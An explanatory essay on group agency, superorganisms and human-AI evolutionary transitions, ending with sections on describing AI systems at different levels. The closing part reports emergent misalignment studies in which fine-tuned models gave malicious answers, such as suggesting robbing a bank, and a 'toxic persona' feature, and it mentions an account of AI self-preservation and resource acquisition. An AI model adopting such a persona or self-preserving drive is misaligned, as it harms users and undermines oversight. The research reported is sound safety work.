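The psychologist Selin Kesebir argued in 2012 that people can partly act as a superorganism. She listed ways in which human groups integrate their members, act as one and settle conflicts in the group's favour. She added that members share a fate and differ little in what they inherit. People conform to norms, identify with their group and rally behind leaders in wartime. Kesebir thought these tendencies were flexible and that threats to the group activate them most.

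Members of a human group differ a great deal genetically, so the claim about inheritance has to depend on culture. In 2009 Adrian Bell, Peter Richerson and Richard McElreath compared genetic and cultural differences between neighbouring countries using F, the share of all variation that lies between groups instead of within them. F averaged about 0.005 for genes and about 0.08 for answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and attitudes.

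From Price's equation, a costly form of cooperation can spread through selection between groups only if

group benefit / individual cost > (1 − F) / F

The benefit has to be about 200 times the cost with the genetic figure, and about 12 times with the cultural one. Selection between human groups therefore has much more cultural variation than genetic variation to act on. But survey answers may differ because of wealth or laws as well as social learning. Also, 92% of the variation is still between people in the same country, whereas that figure would be zero in a group of clones.

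Human societies also don't reproduce the way colonies do. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, accepts that societies vary and that one may replace another, but likens this to grey squirrels replacing red ones in Britain. Even if a government forced successful groups to split in two, the new groups would be mixtures of people and need not resemble the old one, and individuals would still gain by breaking norms that disadvantage them. Rainey thinks this could change only if each group had the equivalent of a queen bee, a prospect he calls "truly horrific".

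People also have children of their own, compete with their neighbours and move between groups. A loan officer can join a rival bank and take her skills with her, and her children inherit nothing from either bank.

Some researchers think a human transition has already begun. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* describes a proposal by Andersson and Czárán that a closed group of people and its culture together form an early kind of organism, the "sociont". They date its origin to more than half a million years ago, when bands joined into tribes with distinct cultures. This partly answers Rainey, because a tribe that splits can pass its language and customs to both halves. The proposal fits modern countries less well, because their people marry foreigners, migrate and adopt one another's customs.

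A human group can be very cooperative, especially in an emergency, but it rarely keeps conflict as low as a beehive does or produces offspring groups. It could still be an agent, because whether a group can form beliefs and make decisions is a separate question.

### Humans and AI as one individual

The partners in an egalitarian transition need not be relatives, and Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could Humans and AI Become a New Evolutionary Individual?*, suggest that humans could undergo one with AI. They imagine a system spread across the world's institutions that advises people, learns from them and gradually changes how they behave. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists some early signs they see, including AI's influence on whom people date and hire, and people's growing reliance on it for memory and decisions. Humans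 might eventually handle reproduction and energy while AI handled information.

Spencer found this kind of dependence between miners and ironworkers, but it is not enough for a major transition. Combinations of humans and AI would also have to vary, reproduce and pass on their differences. The system that Rainey and Hochberg describe does not replicate, and if everyone used the same one, it could not make some combinations more successful than others. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) accepts that such a system would fall short of full individuality. It might still change which people have more children, and so prepare the way for a transition.

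Rainey's 2023 paper describes a simpler route. A law could require everyone to carry an AI device and copy its contents onto their children's devices. Each person and their device would then form a pair, and new pairs would resemble their parent pairs. Rainey calls such outside arrangements scaffolds because they let groups evolve before the groups can do so on their own.

He supports the idea with an experiment on two strains of bacteria that differ only in whether they glow red or green. The experimenters grew mixtures in 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they chose the 30 mixtures closest to an even balance of red and green, which looks yellow, and used each to start two new ones. After 35 rounds, the mixtures were still yellow. When they instead chose wells at random, the faster-growing green strain took over completely.

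The experiment shows that selection from outside can preserve a partnership that would otherwise collapse. Rainey's further claim, that partners can evolve to stay together after the scaffold is gone, rests on mathematical models. People also don't inherit AI in this way now. Parents sometimes hand down a phone with its apps and data, but companies train the underlying models centrally and replace them within months. A child's AI is therefore likely to resemble the neighbours' as much as her parents'. Human generations last more than twenty years, so designers would change the AI many times before natural selection had much effect on the human-AI pairs.

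Someone might also ask why the argument doesn't apply to hammers, which people have handed down for far longer. Rainey replies that AI, unlike a hammer, can quickly learn from its owner and respond to her. This is a reason to expect people to depend more on AI than on hammers, but it doesn't supply the inheritance that the argument lacks.

Companies may be a more realistic case, because their evolution wouldn't be limited by the pace of human generations. Rainey notes in his 2026 paper that businesses vary and compete but do not ordinarily reproduce. If an AI system contained a company's routines, training and decision-making methods, someone could copy it to a new site and recruit new staff. The new company would resemble the old one, and the market would favour the combinations of company and AI that were copied most reliably. Franchises already do something similar with manuals. The staff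 could still leave and would have families of their own, so the AI and its routines are a better candidate for the unit that evolves than the company with all its people.

Rainey warns that making the AI might not put humans in charge of such an individual. They could end up in the position of the mitochondrion, which supplies the complex cell with energy and has lost most of its genes. The mitochondrion descends from one of the two microbes that merged to form that cell, and the other gave rise to the nucleus.

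An evolutionary individual need not have a mind. A redwood, for example, reproduces, competes and evolves without thinking. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, asks what further organisation would make a human–AI combination a cognitive individual as well as an evolutionary one.

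## When is an institution an agent in its own right?

An agent forms beliefs about its surroundings and acts on them to pursue its goals. People often describe institutions this way, as when a newspaper reports that a central bank wants to lower inflation and expects higher interest rates to do so.

### The intentional stance

When we take what Daniel Dennett called the *intentional stance*, we treat a system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will do whatever would best serve those wants if its beliefs were true. We could instead predict from the laws of physics, or from what the system's designers built it to do. Someone playing against a chess program has no time for either, but she can often predict its next move by assuming that it wants to win and has noticed the threat to its queen.

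Under Dennett's test of agency, quoted in List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, a system is an intentional one if treating it as having beliefs and desires makes it "usefully and voluminously predictable". The solar system fails because the laws of motion predict it better. We could say that a thermostat believes the room is cold and wants it warmer, but we gain almost nothing because its mechanism is so simple. We gain much more by treating a supermarket chain this way. If a rival cuts its prices, an analyst who assumes that the chain wants profits and knows about the cut can predict a response without finding out who sets the chain's prices.

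However, successful prediction can have another cause. In 1950 the economist Armen Alchian pointed out that if unprofitable firms go bankrupt, the survivors tend to look like profit-seekers even if they set their prices by habit or luck. To tell whether a particular firm aims to make a profit, we also need to look at how it makes decisions.

### Conditions for a group agent

Christian List and the philosopher Philip Pettit developed the best-known account of such decisions in their book *Group Agency* (2011). They start from a general definition of an agent and then ask whether any groups meet it. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, gives three conditions:

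- *Representation*: it has states that encode how things are, which play the role of beliefs.
- *Motivation*: it has states that encode how it would like things to be, which play the role of desires or goals.
- *Action*: it responds to information and acts on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals, in line with those beliefs.

The conditions don't include having a brain or feelings. A bank's reports on borrowers can serve as its representations of the world and its lending targets as its goals, and its power to grant loans lets it act on both.

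List defends the reality of group agents in much the same way as he defends the reality of higher levels. Social scientists cannot explain what some organised groups do without treating them as agents, and he takes this as a provisional reason to believe that these groups are agents.

The claim about explanation is more plausible for some purposes than for others. Economists who study competition between supermarkets usually treat each chain as a single agent. Those who study executive pay cannot, because they study the difference between what managers want and what would be good for the firm. List accepts that members of a group agent may disagree deeply, as long as we still need to treat the group as an agent to explain its overall behaviour. But we may need to do so at some times and not at others. In a civil war, historians explain more by treating the two sides as agents than by treating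 the state as one.

Many groups are not agents in their own right. The shoppers who happen to be in a supermarket have no common goals. Two people carrying a piano downstairs share an intention, but what each of them intends explains everything they do. List says the same of workers on strike, although a trade union that organises the strike may well be an agent.

### Three judges

A group that acts on beliefs needs a way to form them, and the obvious one is voting. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed that voting can go wrong in courts with several judges. In their example, a defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

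| | Valid contract? | Broken? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but there is a majority for each premise and a majority against the conclusion that follows from them. The defendant therefore wins if the court votes only on the conclusion, but loses if it votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion from the results.

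This problem, the *discursive dilemma*, need not be rare. If each judge tossed a coin to answer each of the first two questions, 6 of the 64 possible combinations of answers, or about 9%, would produce this conflict. In a very large court, the figure would approach 25%. Real judges hear the same evidence and don't answer at random, so these figures don't estimate how often the conflict occurs in real courts.

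List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, give a more striking case. The three workers who own a company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different one of these claims, so all the workers oppose the sacrifice. But each claim has a two-to-one majority, so if the company votes on the claims separately, it will make a sacrifice that none of its owners supports.

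The problem also arises when groups decide questions months apart. A political party might vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending, and a majority may well oppose that.

### Why no simple voting rule works

A better voting rule might seem to be the answer. List and Pettit proved that no rule can meet three modest conditions and always produce a rational set of judgments:

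- *Universal domain*: the rule works for every combination of views that rational members might hold.
- *Anonymity*: it makes no difference which member holds which view.
- *Systematicity*: the group's judgment on each proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for all propositions.

A rational set of judgments must be complete (it takes a side on every question), consistent, and deductively closed (it includes whatever follows from it). The theorem applies to any group of two or more people who judge at least two separate propositions, P and Q, as well as "P and Q" and its negation.

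The table contains the main idea of the proof. Let P be "there was a valid contract" and Q "the defendant broke it". Exactly two judges accept P, two accept Q and two accept "not both P and Q". Anonymity makes it irrelevant that these are different pairs of judges, and systematicity requires the court to treat equally supported propositions alike, so it must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, it also contradicts itself, because completeness then requires it to accept "P and Q", which implies P.

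The same can happen in any larger group with an odd number of members. In a group of five, two members could accept both P and Q, one only P, one only Q and one neither, so that each of the three propositions has three supporters. In a group with an even number, half the members may accept a proposition and the other half its negation. Under the rule, the group must then accept both or reject both.

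List and Pettit compare their result to Kenneth Arrow's theorem about combining people's preferences. As with Arrow's theorem, groups can escape by giving up one of the conditions:

- They can talk until their views line up from left to right, so that on every question those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. The majority then always agrees with the person in the middle. This gives up universal domain.
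- They can give one person, or a small board, the authority to settle conflicts, which gives up anonymity.
- They can vote on some propositions first and let the results decide the rest, as the court does when it votes on premises. This gives up systematicity, and members may disagree about which propositions should come first.
- They can accept only what a large majority supports. With three questions, a majority of more than two thirds guarantees consistency, but the group will often have no view at all.

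A court that votes on the premises can reach different verdicts even when its judges' opinions about liability stay the same. In the table, one of the three judges thinks the defendant is liable, and the court finds against the defendant. Suppose Judge 3 had agreed with Judge 2 that there was a contract but that the defendant kept to it. Just one judge would think the defendant liable, as before, but the court would find in his favour.

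A company can accept a sacrifice that all its owners oppose. This is a problem for the philosopher Anthony Quinton, who thought that talk of a group's beliefs was "plainly metaphorical" and really about its members. In his example, saying that the industrial working class is determined to resist a law means that most industrial workers are. That is plausible for a social class, but it doesn't explain the company's decision.

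The theorem shows that a group needs more than a majority vote on each question to make sure its views are consistent, so the group's view on a question can differ from what most of its members think. It doesn't show that groups have minds beyond what their members do. The court's judgments still supervene on the judges' votes and the rules they follow, since anyone who knows these can work out the verdict, and a computer could apply the same rules without anyone calling it a judge.

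### Pettit's test

In *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003), Pettit argues that any group with a lasting purpose will face this problem and will have to "collectivise reason", which means making the group's judgments consistent even when its members' votes are not. A club that promises its members low fees and its creditors prompt payment will lose the trust of both if it holds each vote without regard to earlier ones.

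This suggests that we can tell a group agent from a mere collection by confronting the group with its past statements and seeing whether it responds. If a customer shows a bank that its refusal of her loan contradicts its published policy, the bank may reverse the decision, change the policy or explain why the case is different. A crowd has nobody to whom she could make a similar complaint. Pettit argues in *How to tell if a group is an agent* (2014) that, in practice, we can establish that a group is an agent only by interacting with it in this way, directly or indirectly. The group agents we recognise can all make contracts and commitments.

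This test is stricter than Dennett's, which helps when judging groups of people. A bank run may look like a coordinated attack, but it fails the test because nobody can negotiate with it. The test is less suitable for groups of animals, since a dog is an agent even though it can't sign a contract.

Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, raises a puzzle about how group agents begin. Pettit says that people form a group agent by undertaking to reason together, but it seems the group would already have to be an agent to do this. A possible solution is to distinguish joint action from group agency. The founders of a company can agree on its rules as individuals, just as two people can agree to move a piano, and the company can start making its own decisions once people follow those rules.

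### How intelligent are groups?

Some psychologists have tried to measure how well groups think. In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues reported on 699 people who worked in groups of two to five on tasks such as puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. Groups that did well on one kind of task tended to do well on others. In the first of their two studies, a single factor, which they called collective intelligence, explained 43% of the variation in scores. Its correlation with the members' average intelligence was only 0.15, or about 2% of the variation. Groups scored higher if they had more women, if their members were good at reading other people's emotions, and if they shared the talking more equally.

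Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta got very different results in 2017. In their three studies of 312 people in total, individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, and neither the number of women nor equal turn-taking helped.

In 2021 Christoph Riedl, Woolley and others pooled 22 studies, with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor, and how members worked together predicted it better than their individual skill did. Their sample is far larger than Bates and Gupta's, so it is better evidence that groups differ in how well they combine their members' abilities. But because Woolley took part, the analysis isn't an independent check of her earlier work.

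None of these studies tested for agency. The experimenters chose the tasks, and a group that met for a few hours had no lasting commitments to keep consistent. A badly run ministry might do worse on the same tasks and still be an agent, because it has policies and a budget and can answer for both.

### Individualists and legal fictions

*Methodological individualists* hold that social scientists should explain events by the beliefs, aims and circumstances of individual people. Popper was one of them, despite his belief in World 3. An individualist can agree that banks exist and still consider "the bank refused the loan" an unfinished explanation until we know who refused it and why.

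List and Pettit agree that a group acts only through its members, but they deny that an account of the members is always the better explanation. If a bank's rules would have led any credit committee to refuse a loan, the committee members' names and motives make no difference to the result, much as the exact positions of the molecules make no difference to a thermostat. The individualists' case is stronger when the outcome depends on who is in charge. If a founder settles every question in her company, the company's beliefs are hers, and describing the company as well as the founder adds little.

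Another individualist alternative explains what groups do by close coordination between people, without group agents. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, contrasts List and Pettit's view with the psychologist Michael Tomasello's research on how people align their intentions. Aligned intentions are probably enough to explain a hunting party, but they are less helpful for explaining a multinational company, where most employees never meet and may not know the company's plans.

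Critics also object that believers in corporate agents count the same intentions twice, once in the managers and again in the company. Kendy Hess replies in *Re-bunking corporate agency* that this misreads the position. She also argues that a corporate agent is a material thing, not a ghostly one, even though its parts are scattered and take part voluntarily. The example of the company that made the pay sacrifice supports her on double-counting, because none of its owners had concluded that they should make the sacrifice.

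Under the *fiction theory*, a corporation is a person only because the law pretends it is. Historians often trace this theory to Pope Innocent IV in the thirteenth century. The American philosopher John Dewey thought the whole debate about corporate personhood was "needlessly encumbered with a mass of traditional doctrines". Singer (2019) calls this probably one of the most quoted passages in that debate, and reads Dewey as saying that theories about what a corporation is have little practical relevance.

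The fiction theory may well be right about legal persons, but legal persons and group agents are not the same. A shell company with no staff and no business is a legal person but has no beliefs or plans, while a criminal gang may have both without any legal standing. Gindis and Singer, in *The Corporate Baby in the Bathwater*, argue that corporate personhood is not a problem in itself once we separate it from biological, metaphysical and moral claims.

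Whether a company is an agent can affect who is responsible for a harm. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank and almost 200 people died. An inquiry found that the operating company was careless about safety at every level, but List recounts that nobody bore legal responsibility in proportion to the harm. If the company was a moral agent in its own right, it could have been responsible for more than the sum of its employees' failings.

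List admits that the wish to hold someone responsible does not show that there is anyone to hold responsible. If an unforeseeable stampede injures people in a crowded street, there may be nobody to blame. He therefore also requires that a responsible group be able to make moral judgments and act on them, have access to the relevant information, and control its choices. A company with a safety department and a board that can overrule its managers could plausibly meet these conditions, but a crowd of pedestrians could not.

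### Kusch's criticisms

Martin Kusch's objections concern persons more than agents. In their book, List and Pettit distinguish an "intrinsicist" conception, on which something is a person because of its inner nature, from the "performative" conception they prefer, on which a person is anything that can play a person's part in dealings with others. In *The Metaphysics and Politics of Corporate Personhood* (2014), Kusch argues that this division does not fit the history of the idea and hides the political battles behind it. He thinks that "person", when applied to groups, is an essentially contested concept, one whose proper use people will go on disputing. He also doubts that List and Pettit's theory has any practical consequences or helps guard against corporate power.

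One of Kusch's referees suggested that List and Pettit could take what they needed from history. Kusch answered that they were free to choose but had not justified their choices. He also conceded that he had not worked out an alternative, but rightly denied that a critic needs one.

His criticisms seem fair as an account of how people have used the word "person". Lawyers have had political and commercial reasons for calling corporations persons, and a definition won't end the argument over whether they are. But he criticizes only one chapter, on personhood, and a company could meet the three conditions for agency even if people never agreed on whether to call it a person.

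### Could a group be conscious?

List (2015), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, distinguishes two meanings of "conscious". *Awareness* means having information available for reasoning, reporting and action. *Experience* is what it feels like to have a headache or see red. List thinks groups can literally have awareness, but whether they have experience is a separate question. For example, the FBI can be aware of a fact in an investigation, and his own university in a sense sleeps through the holidays and wakes only for an emergency.

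Eric Schwitzgebel thinks that materialists, who hold that consciousness results from the way matter is organised, should take seriously the possibility that a country is conscious. *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (Schwitzgebel, 2014) begins with two imaginary species. Sirian "supersquids" have brains spread across a thousand limbs, which can detach and swim away while exchanging light signals. Antarean "antheads" look like woolly mammoths but have ten million insects in place of neurons. They enjoy Shakespeare, although no insect inside them knows who he is. Most materialists would accept that creatures who talk and behave so much like us are conscious. If so, a conscious being can have gaps between its parts, and the parts can be animals.

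Schwitzgebel then argues that the United States has the features that materialists think make brains special. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁴ in total. The country has about 3 × 10⁸ people, with some 10⁸ light-sensitive cells in each eye. Counting one eye per person, if one in 300 of those cells is responding to something other people have made or done, the country also has 10¹⁴ connections. It also pursues goals, responds to threats and monitors itself, for instance through its census, and Schwitzgebel thinks it does these things at least as well as a rabbit.

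The number of connections is weak evidence, since a large download also transfers a lot of information. The comparison with a rabbit is better, but its strength depends on how closely the functions have to match. We believe that the antheads have experiences largely because they describe them. The United States issues statements about trade and defence, but none of them reports a feeling that its officials and citizens do not have.

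Philosophers have suggested several principles that would exclude the United States from being conscious. Hilary Putnam stipulated that nothing that feels pain can have parts that feel pain, because he wanted to exclude swarms of bees. Schwitzgebel answers with an example from Ned Block, in which tiny conscious creatures take over the work of your neurons. On Putnam's rule you would lose consciousness, even though you still behaved the same way and said you were conscious.

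David Chalmers suggested, without endorsing it, that a country's abilities may come mostly from the abilities of its people and only slightly from how they interact. Schwitzgebel replied that specialised parts of our own brains also do much of the processing and then share their results. Kammerer (2015) proposed another principle in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious*, but Schwitzgebel objected in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* that it seems ad hoc and might not exclude real groups anyway.

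These replies show how hard it is to justify a rule against group consciousness, but the lack of such a rule is not evidence that any group is conscious. Schwitzgebel isn't sure whether his argument is a reason to believe that the United States is conscious, a challenge to materialists, or a reason to distrust ambitious theories of mind.

List's doubts rest on Giulio Tononi's *integrated information theory*, according to which a system is more conscious the more its parts depend on one another. To measure this, we divide the system in two so that the halves depend on each other as little as possible. The dependence that remains, adjusted for the size of the halves, is called Φ (phi).

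If two on/off switches each reverse their own position at every step, neither depends on the other and Φ is 0. If each instead copies the other's position, setting one at random creates one bit of uncertainty about the other's next position. Adding the bits from both directions gives a Φ of 2 on the simplified definition that List uses.

List gives three reasons to expect a low Φ in companies and states. Their departments are fairly self-contained, like the rooms in Simon's building. Even a board of directors would keep working to some extent if some members began to act at random, because the others would respond sensibly. And most of the thinking happens inside individual heads. He concludes that a typical group agent has a much lower Φ than a mouse's brain.

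Tononi's theory also includes an *exclusion postulate*. When one system is part of another, only the one with the higher Φ is conscious, so a group would not be conscious if its members had a higher Φ. Schwitzgebel points out the odd consequence that one more postal vote could make every voter unconscious, if the election were large enough and had enough questions on the ballot for the electorate's Φ to overtake that of a single brain. List's first argument works without the postulate. It requires only that a high Φ is necessary for much consciousness, so it would still hold if someone discovered a system with a high Φ and no experiences.

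But the theory is controversial, and List estimates Φ from general considerations instead of calculating it. *What it might be like to be a group agent* argues that he dismisses group consciousness too quickly, because groups could in principle be integrated enough to be conscious. List allows for this in science-fiction cases, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. If integration matters, his reasons make it unlikely that existing companies and states have much consciousness, and nobody has produced direct evidence that they have any.

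List concludes from this that a company should answer for an oil spill but has no welfare of its own, because it has no experiences. Any rights we give it must therefore benefit people, or perhaps animals.

### From beehives to ideologies

A useful description doesn't settle whether a group is an agent, an organism or conscious, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

| | Useful description? | Agent? | Organism? | Conscious? |
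|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee colony | Yes, when it chooses a nest | Probably, in a basic sense | Yes, if conflict stays low | No good evidence |
| Firm | Yes, in studies of competition | Often, if it keeps its decisions consistent | No, its staff have separate interests | Unlikely |
| State | Yes, in much of foreign policy | Often, but less so when divided | No, it has too much internal conflict | Disputed, but unlikely |
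| Market | Sometimes, as shorthand for prices | No, only its traders have goals | No | No good evidence |
| Ideology | Sometimes, when it spreads at its believers' expense | No good evidence | No | No good evidence |

When a honeybee swarm needs a home, scouts inspect possible sites and dance to advertise the ones they find. They dance more for better sites, which attracts more scouts, and the swarm leaves once enough have gathered at one site. Few scouts visit more than one site, but the swarm usually chooses a good one. The distribution of scouts represents the options and guides the swarm towards a goal, so the swarm plausibly meets List's three conditions, though it fails Pettit's test because nobody can hold it to a promise.

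A market is not an agent in its own right, although financial journalists report what "the market" thinks and prices do combine information from many people. If a bad harvest makes wheat more expensive, bakers buy less and farmers plant more for reasons of their own. If wheat stays scarce, some traders may look for another way to supply it, but the market does not. The company that runs the exchange can be an agent, but it is not the market.

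Some internet writers call an ideology an *egregore*, an occultist's word for a being that a group's shared thoughts bring into existence. They point out that an ideology can recruit followers, punish doubters and outlast its founders, as if it wanted to survive. Dawkins's chain letter also spreads in a way that harms its readers, but it has no wants. To show that an ideology is an agent, we would have to find beliefs and goals that belong to it rather than to its followers or their organisations. When a movement changes its tactics after a defeat, we can usually find a committee that chose the new ones, or many members who each drew the same lesson. If a party's executive notices that two of the party's promises conflict, it can drop one, but the same contradiction can remain in the party's ideology for a century unless a person or organisation removes it.

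## At which layer should an AI system be described?

A large language model is a program that predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, in a piece of text. Suppose a bank's website has a chatbot built on such a model. A customer asks whether she can skip next month's mortgage payment, and the chatbot replies that borrowers can skip one payment a year. There are at least five ways to describe what happened.

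An engineer can describe the *hardware*, in which electrical charge moves through billions of transistors in a data centre. This description has its own levels. *A system of different layers of abstraction for artificial intelligence* (Serb and Prodromakis, 2019) notes that a full model of one transistor can have more than 300 parameters, while a designer working with logic gates needs little more than a table of inputs and outputs and a list of delays. Engineers build gates so that small differences between transistors don't change a gate's output.

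The *trained weights* are billions of numbers that determine how the model produces the next token from a piece of text. The bank's supplier can copy them to different chips in another country and get nearly the same replies, so they are a clear case of multiple realisation. But nobody can read the numbers and tell why the chatbot gave this reply.

To explain the reply, we need the *algorithm*, the procedure that the weights carry out. The researcher Chris Olah compares weights to a compiled program, which a computer can run but people can hardly read. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to recover something like a readable version of the program.

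The customer mostly deals with a *character*, a polite assistant that says "I" and apologises for delays. The same weights could generate a swindler's dialogue for a novelist, so the character is distinct from the weights.

The chatbot is also a *service* that the bank offers under a contract and the law. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website gave the passenger wrong information about refunds. Studying the model's weights could not have shown who had to pay.

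*An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) uses Aristotle's distinction between matter and form to order similar descriptions. Hardware is the matter for computing infrastructure, the infrastructure is the matter for a trained model, and the model is the matter for a service, which belongs to institutions. On this view, artefacts get their ends from outside. A bed is for sleeping only because people make it and use it that way. People can impose different ends at different levels, and these may conflict. For example, the supplier may have trained the model to be helpful, while the bank wants it to reduce the number of phone calls.

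Fourie uses this to explain why an AI system might try to preserve itself or acquire resources. A system needs to keep running in order to complete a long task, just as a saw has to be hard if it is to cut. The tendency can come from the purpose imposed on the system, without any inner drive.

The scheme has no place for the character, and the relation of matter to form would describe it poorly. One set of weights can produce thousands of different characters at once, whereas a piece of wood can be only one bed at a time. The character may also differ from anything the designers meant to impose.

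Serb and Prodromakis suggest that a good division into levels has few connections between one level and the next, and boundaries that line up with those of the level below. The designers of a processor know where these boundaries are because they chose them. Nobody chose such boundaries inside a trained network, so researchers have to find the useful levels by experiment. Serb and Prodromakis ask how brain researchers can be sure that they aren't explaining things "in units of 1.5 gates", and researchers who study trained networks face the same question.

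### Marr's levels applied to language models

David Marr distinguished three levels at which a system can be described. The *computational* level is what the system computes, the *algorithmic* level is the procedure it uses, and the *implementation* level is the hardware that runs the procedure. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies these levels to AI and puts artificial neurons at the implementation level. But artificial neurons are themselves software running on chips, so what counts as implementation depends on where the analysis starts.

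The computational level is unusually easy to study in a language model, because its designers wrote the training objective. A system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where how common it is shouldn't matter. Ku and colleagues describe tests of this prediction on OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4. When GPT-4 had to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 but only 17% if it was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. It decoded 51% of messages in a simple cipher when the messages were likely sentences, and 13% when they were unlikely strings of words.

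The figures are too old to describe current models, but they show that a description at this level can predict behavior that another description might miss. Someone who thought of GPT-4 as a careful assistant would have expected it to count to 29 if it could count to 30, as a person can.

The algorithmic level is harder to describe. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) argues that researchers can study it by changing either the words they give a model or its internal activity, and that both count as causal experiments. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), which also sorts research by Marr's levels, finds that the explanations so far are partial and cover simpler processes than the abilities people most want to understand.

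Marr's scheme starts from a task, such as counting or decoding. It gives less guidance about a trait that might affect how a model handles every task.

### From insecure code to robbing a bank

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training it further on a small set of 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws. The model then also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) puts the rate of malicious answers at about 20% for GPT-4o and 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. The effect disappeared when the training requests explained that the user needed insecure code for a computer security class.

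The result makes more sense if fine-tuning changed the character that speaks than if it only taught GPT-4o a bad programming habit, which should have left its other answers the same. Someone who secretly puts flaws in other people's programs may well give malicious advice too, but a teacher who supplies flawed code on request need not.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested this idea at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They asked each copy 44 unrelated questions and counted the answers that showed malice or encouraged illegal or unethical acts. Training on wrong answers in any field caused broad misalignment, while training on correct answers didn't. OpenAI's *Toward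 understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives an example. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, the original model listed freelance work first, while a copy trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first.

To find the cause, Wang and colleagues compared the model's internal activity before and after the training. At each token, this activity is a long list of numbers. A *sparse autoencoder*, a second network, re-expresses the list as a combination of a few "features", each of which is a fixed pattern, or direction, across the whole list. From 2.1 million features they selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most. They then "steered" GPT-4o with each one, replacing its activity h with

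h + c × d

where d is the feature's direction and c the strength of the push. Ten features had the strongest effect on misalignment.

The most powerful feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Pushing the original GPT-4o towards it produced answers in the style of a comically evil character, while pushing the misaligned copies away from it reduced their bad answers. The feature also separated every misaligned copy in the study from every aligned one. It became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, a level at which the 44 questions revealed no misalignment.

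This is good evidence for describing an AI system at the level of character. Changing the feature changes the behaviour across many topics, so the feature passes the interventionist test for causes. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four other models, and steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They searched a million web documents for the origin of the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

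In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not to more factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm did lead to factual errors. No misaligned copy behaved as any single feature would predict, so "the model became a villain" is too simple a description. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) also separates traits that we might expect to go together, in an experiment that uses two methods to steer Meta's Llama-3.3-70B towards honesty.

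| Llama-3.3-70B | Misaligned answers | Score on a test of honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 56.3% |
| After training on risky financial advice | 40.7% | 46.2% |
| The same, steered towards honesty (method 1) | 24.2% | 79.4% |
| The same, steered towards honesty (method 2) | 20.8% | 74.6% |

Steering made the model more honest than it had been at the start, yet more than a fifth of its answers were still misaligned.

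Another explanation doesn't mention characters. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reviews work by Anna Soligo and colleagues, who found that different narrow datasets push models in nearly the same internal direction. They argue that training produces the broad change because it is easier to reach than a narrow one. This explains why the change is broad but not why it is villainous, so it complements the character explanation more than it replaces it.

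It is less clear how long the change lasts. Wang and colleagues reversed nearly all the misalignment caused by training on insecure code with about 120 examples of secure code, and correct health advice worked almost as well. But *Knowingly Wrong* also describes later experiments by Jan Dubiński and colleagues, in which the misalignment no longer appeared in general tests after such corrective training but remained on prompts that resembled the original training. A single description such as "malicious" or "harmless" may therefore not fit even one set of weights, because the model's character can depend on the conversation.

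AI developers already work at this level. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists developing the "ideal persona" for its assistant, Claude, among its alignment team's tasks. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues in *A Case for Model Persona Research* that studying personas is an especially promising way to influence how models behave in situations their training did not cover.

### Are neurons the right parts?

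Wang and colleagues needed a second network to find their features because many researchers had given up on interpreting a model's own neurons, the units that each combine their inputs into one number. One neuron in an early image model, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network has more concepts than neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons, and unrelated concepts share them. If so, a neuron is as bad a unit of explanation as 1.5 gates.

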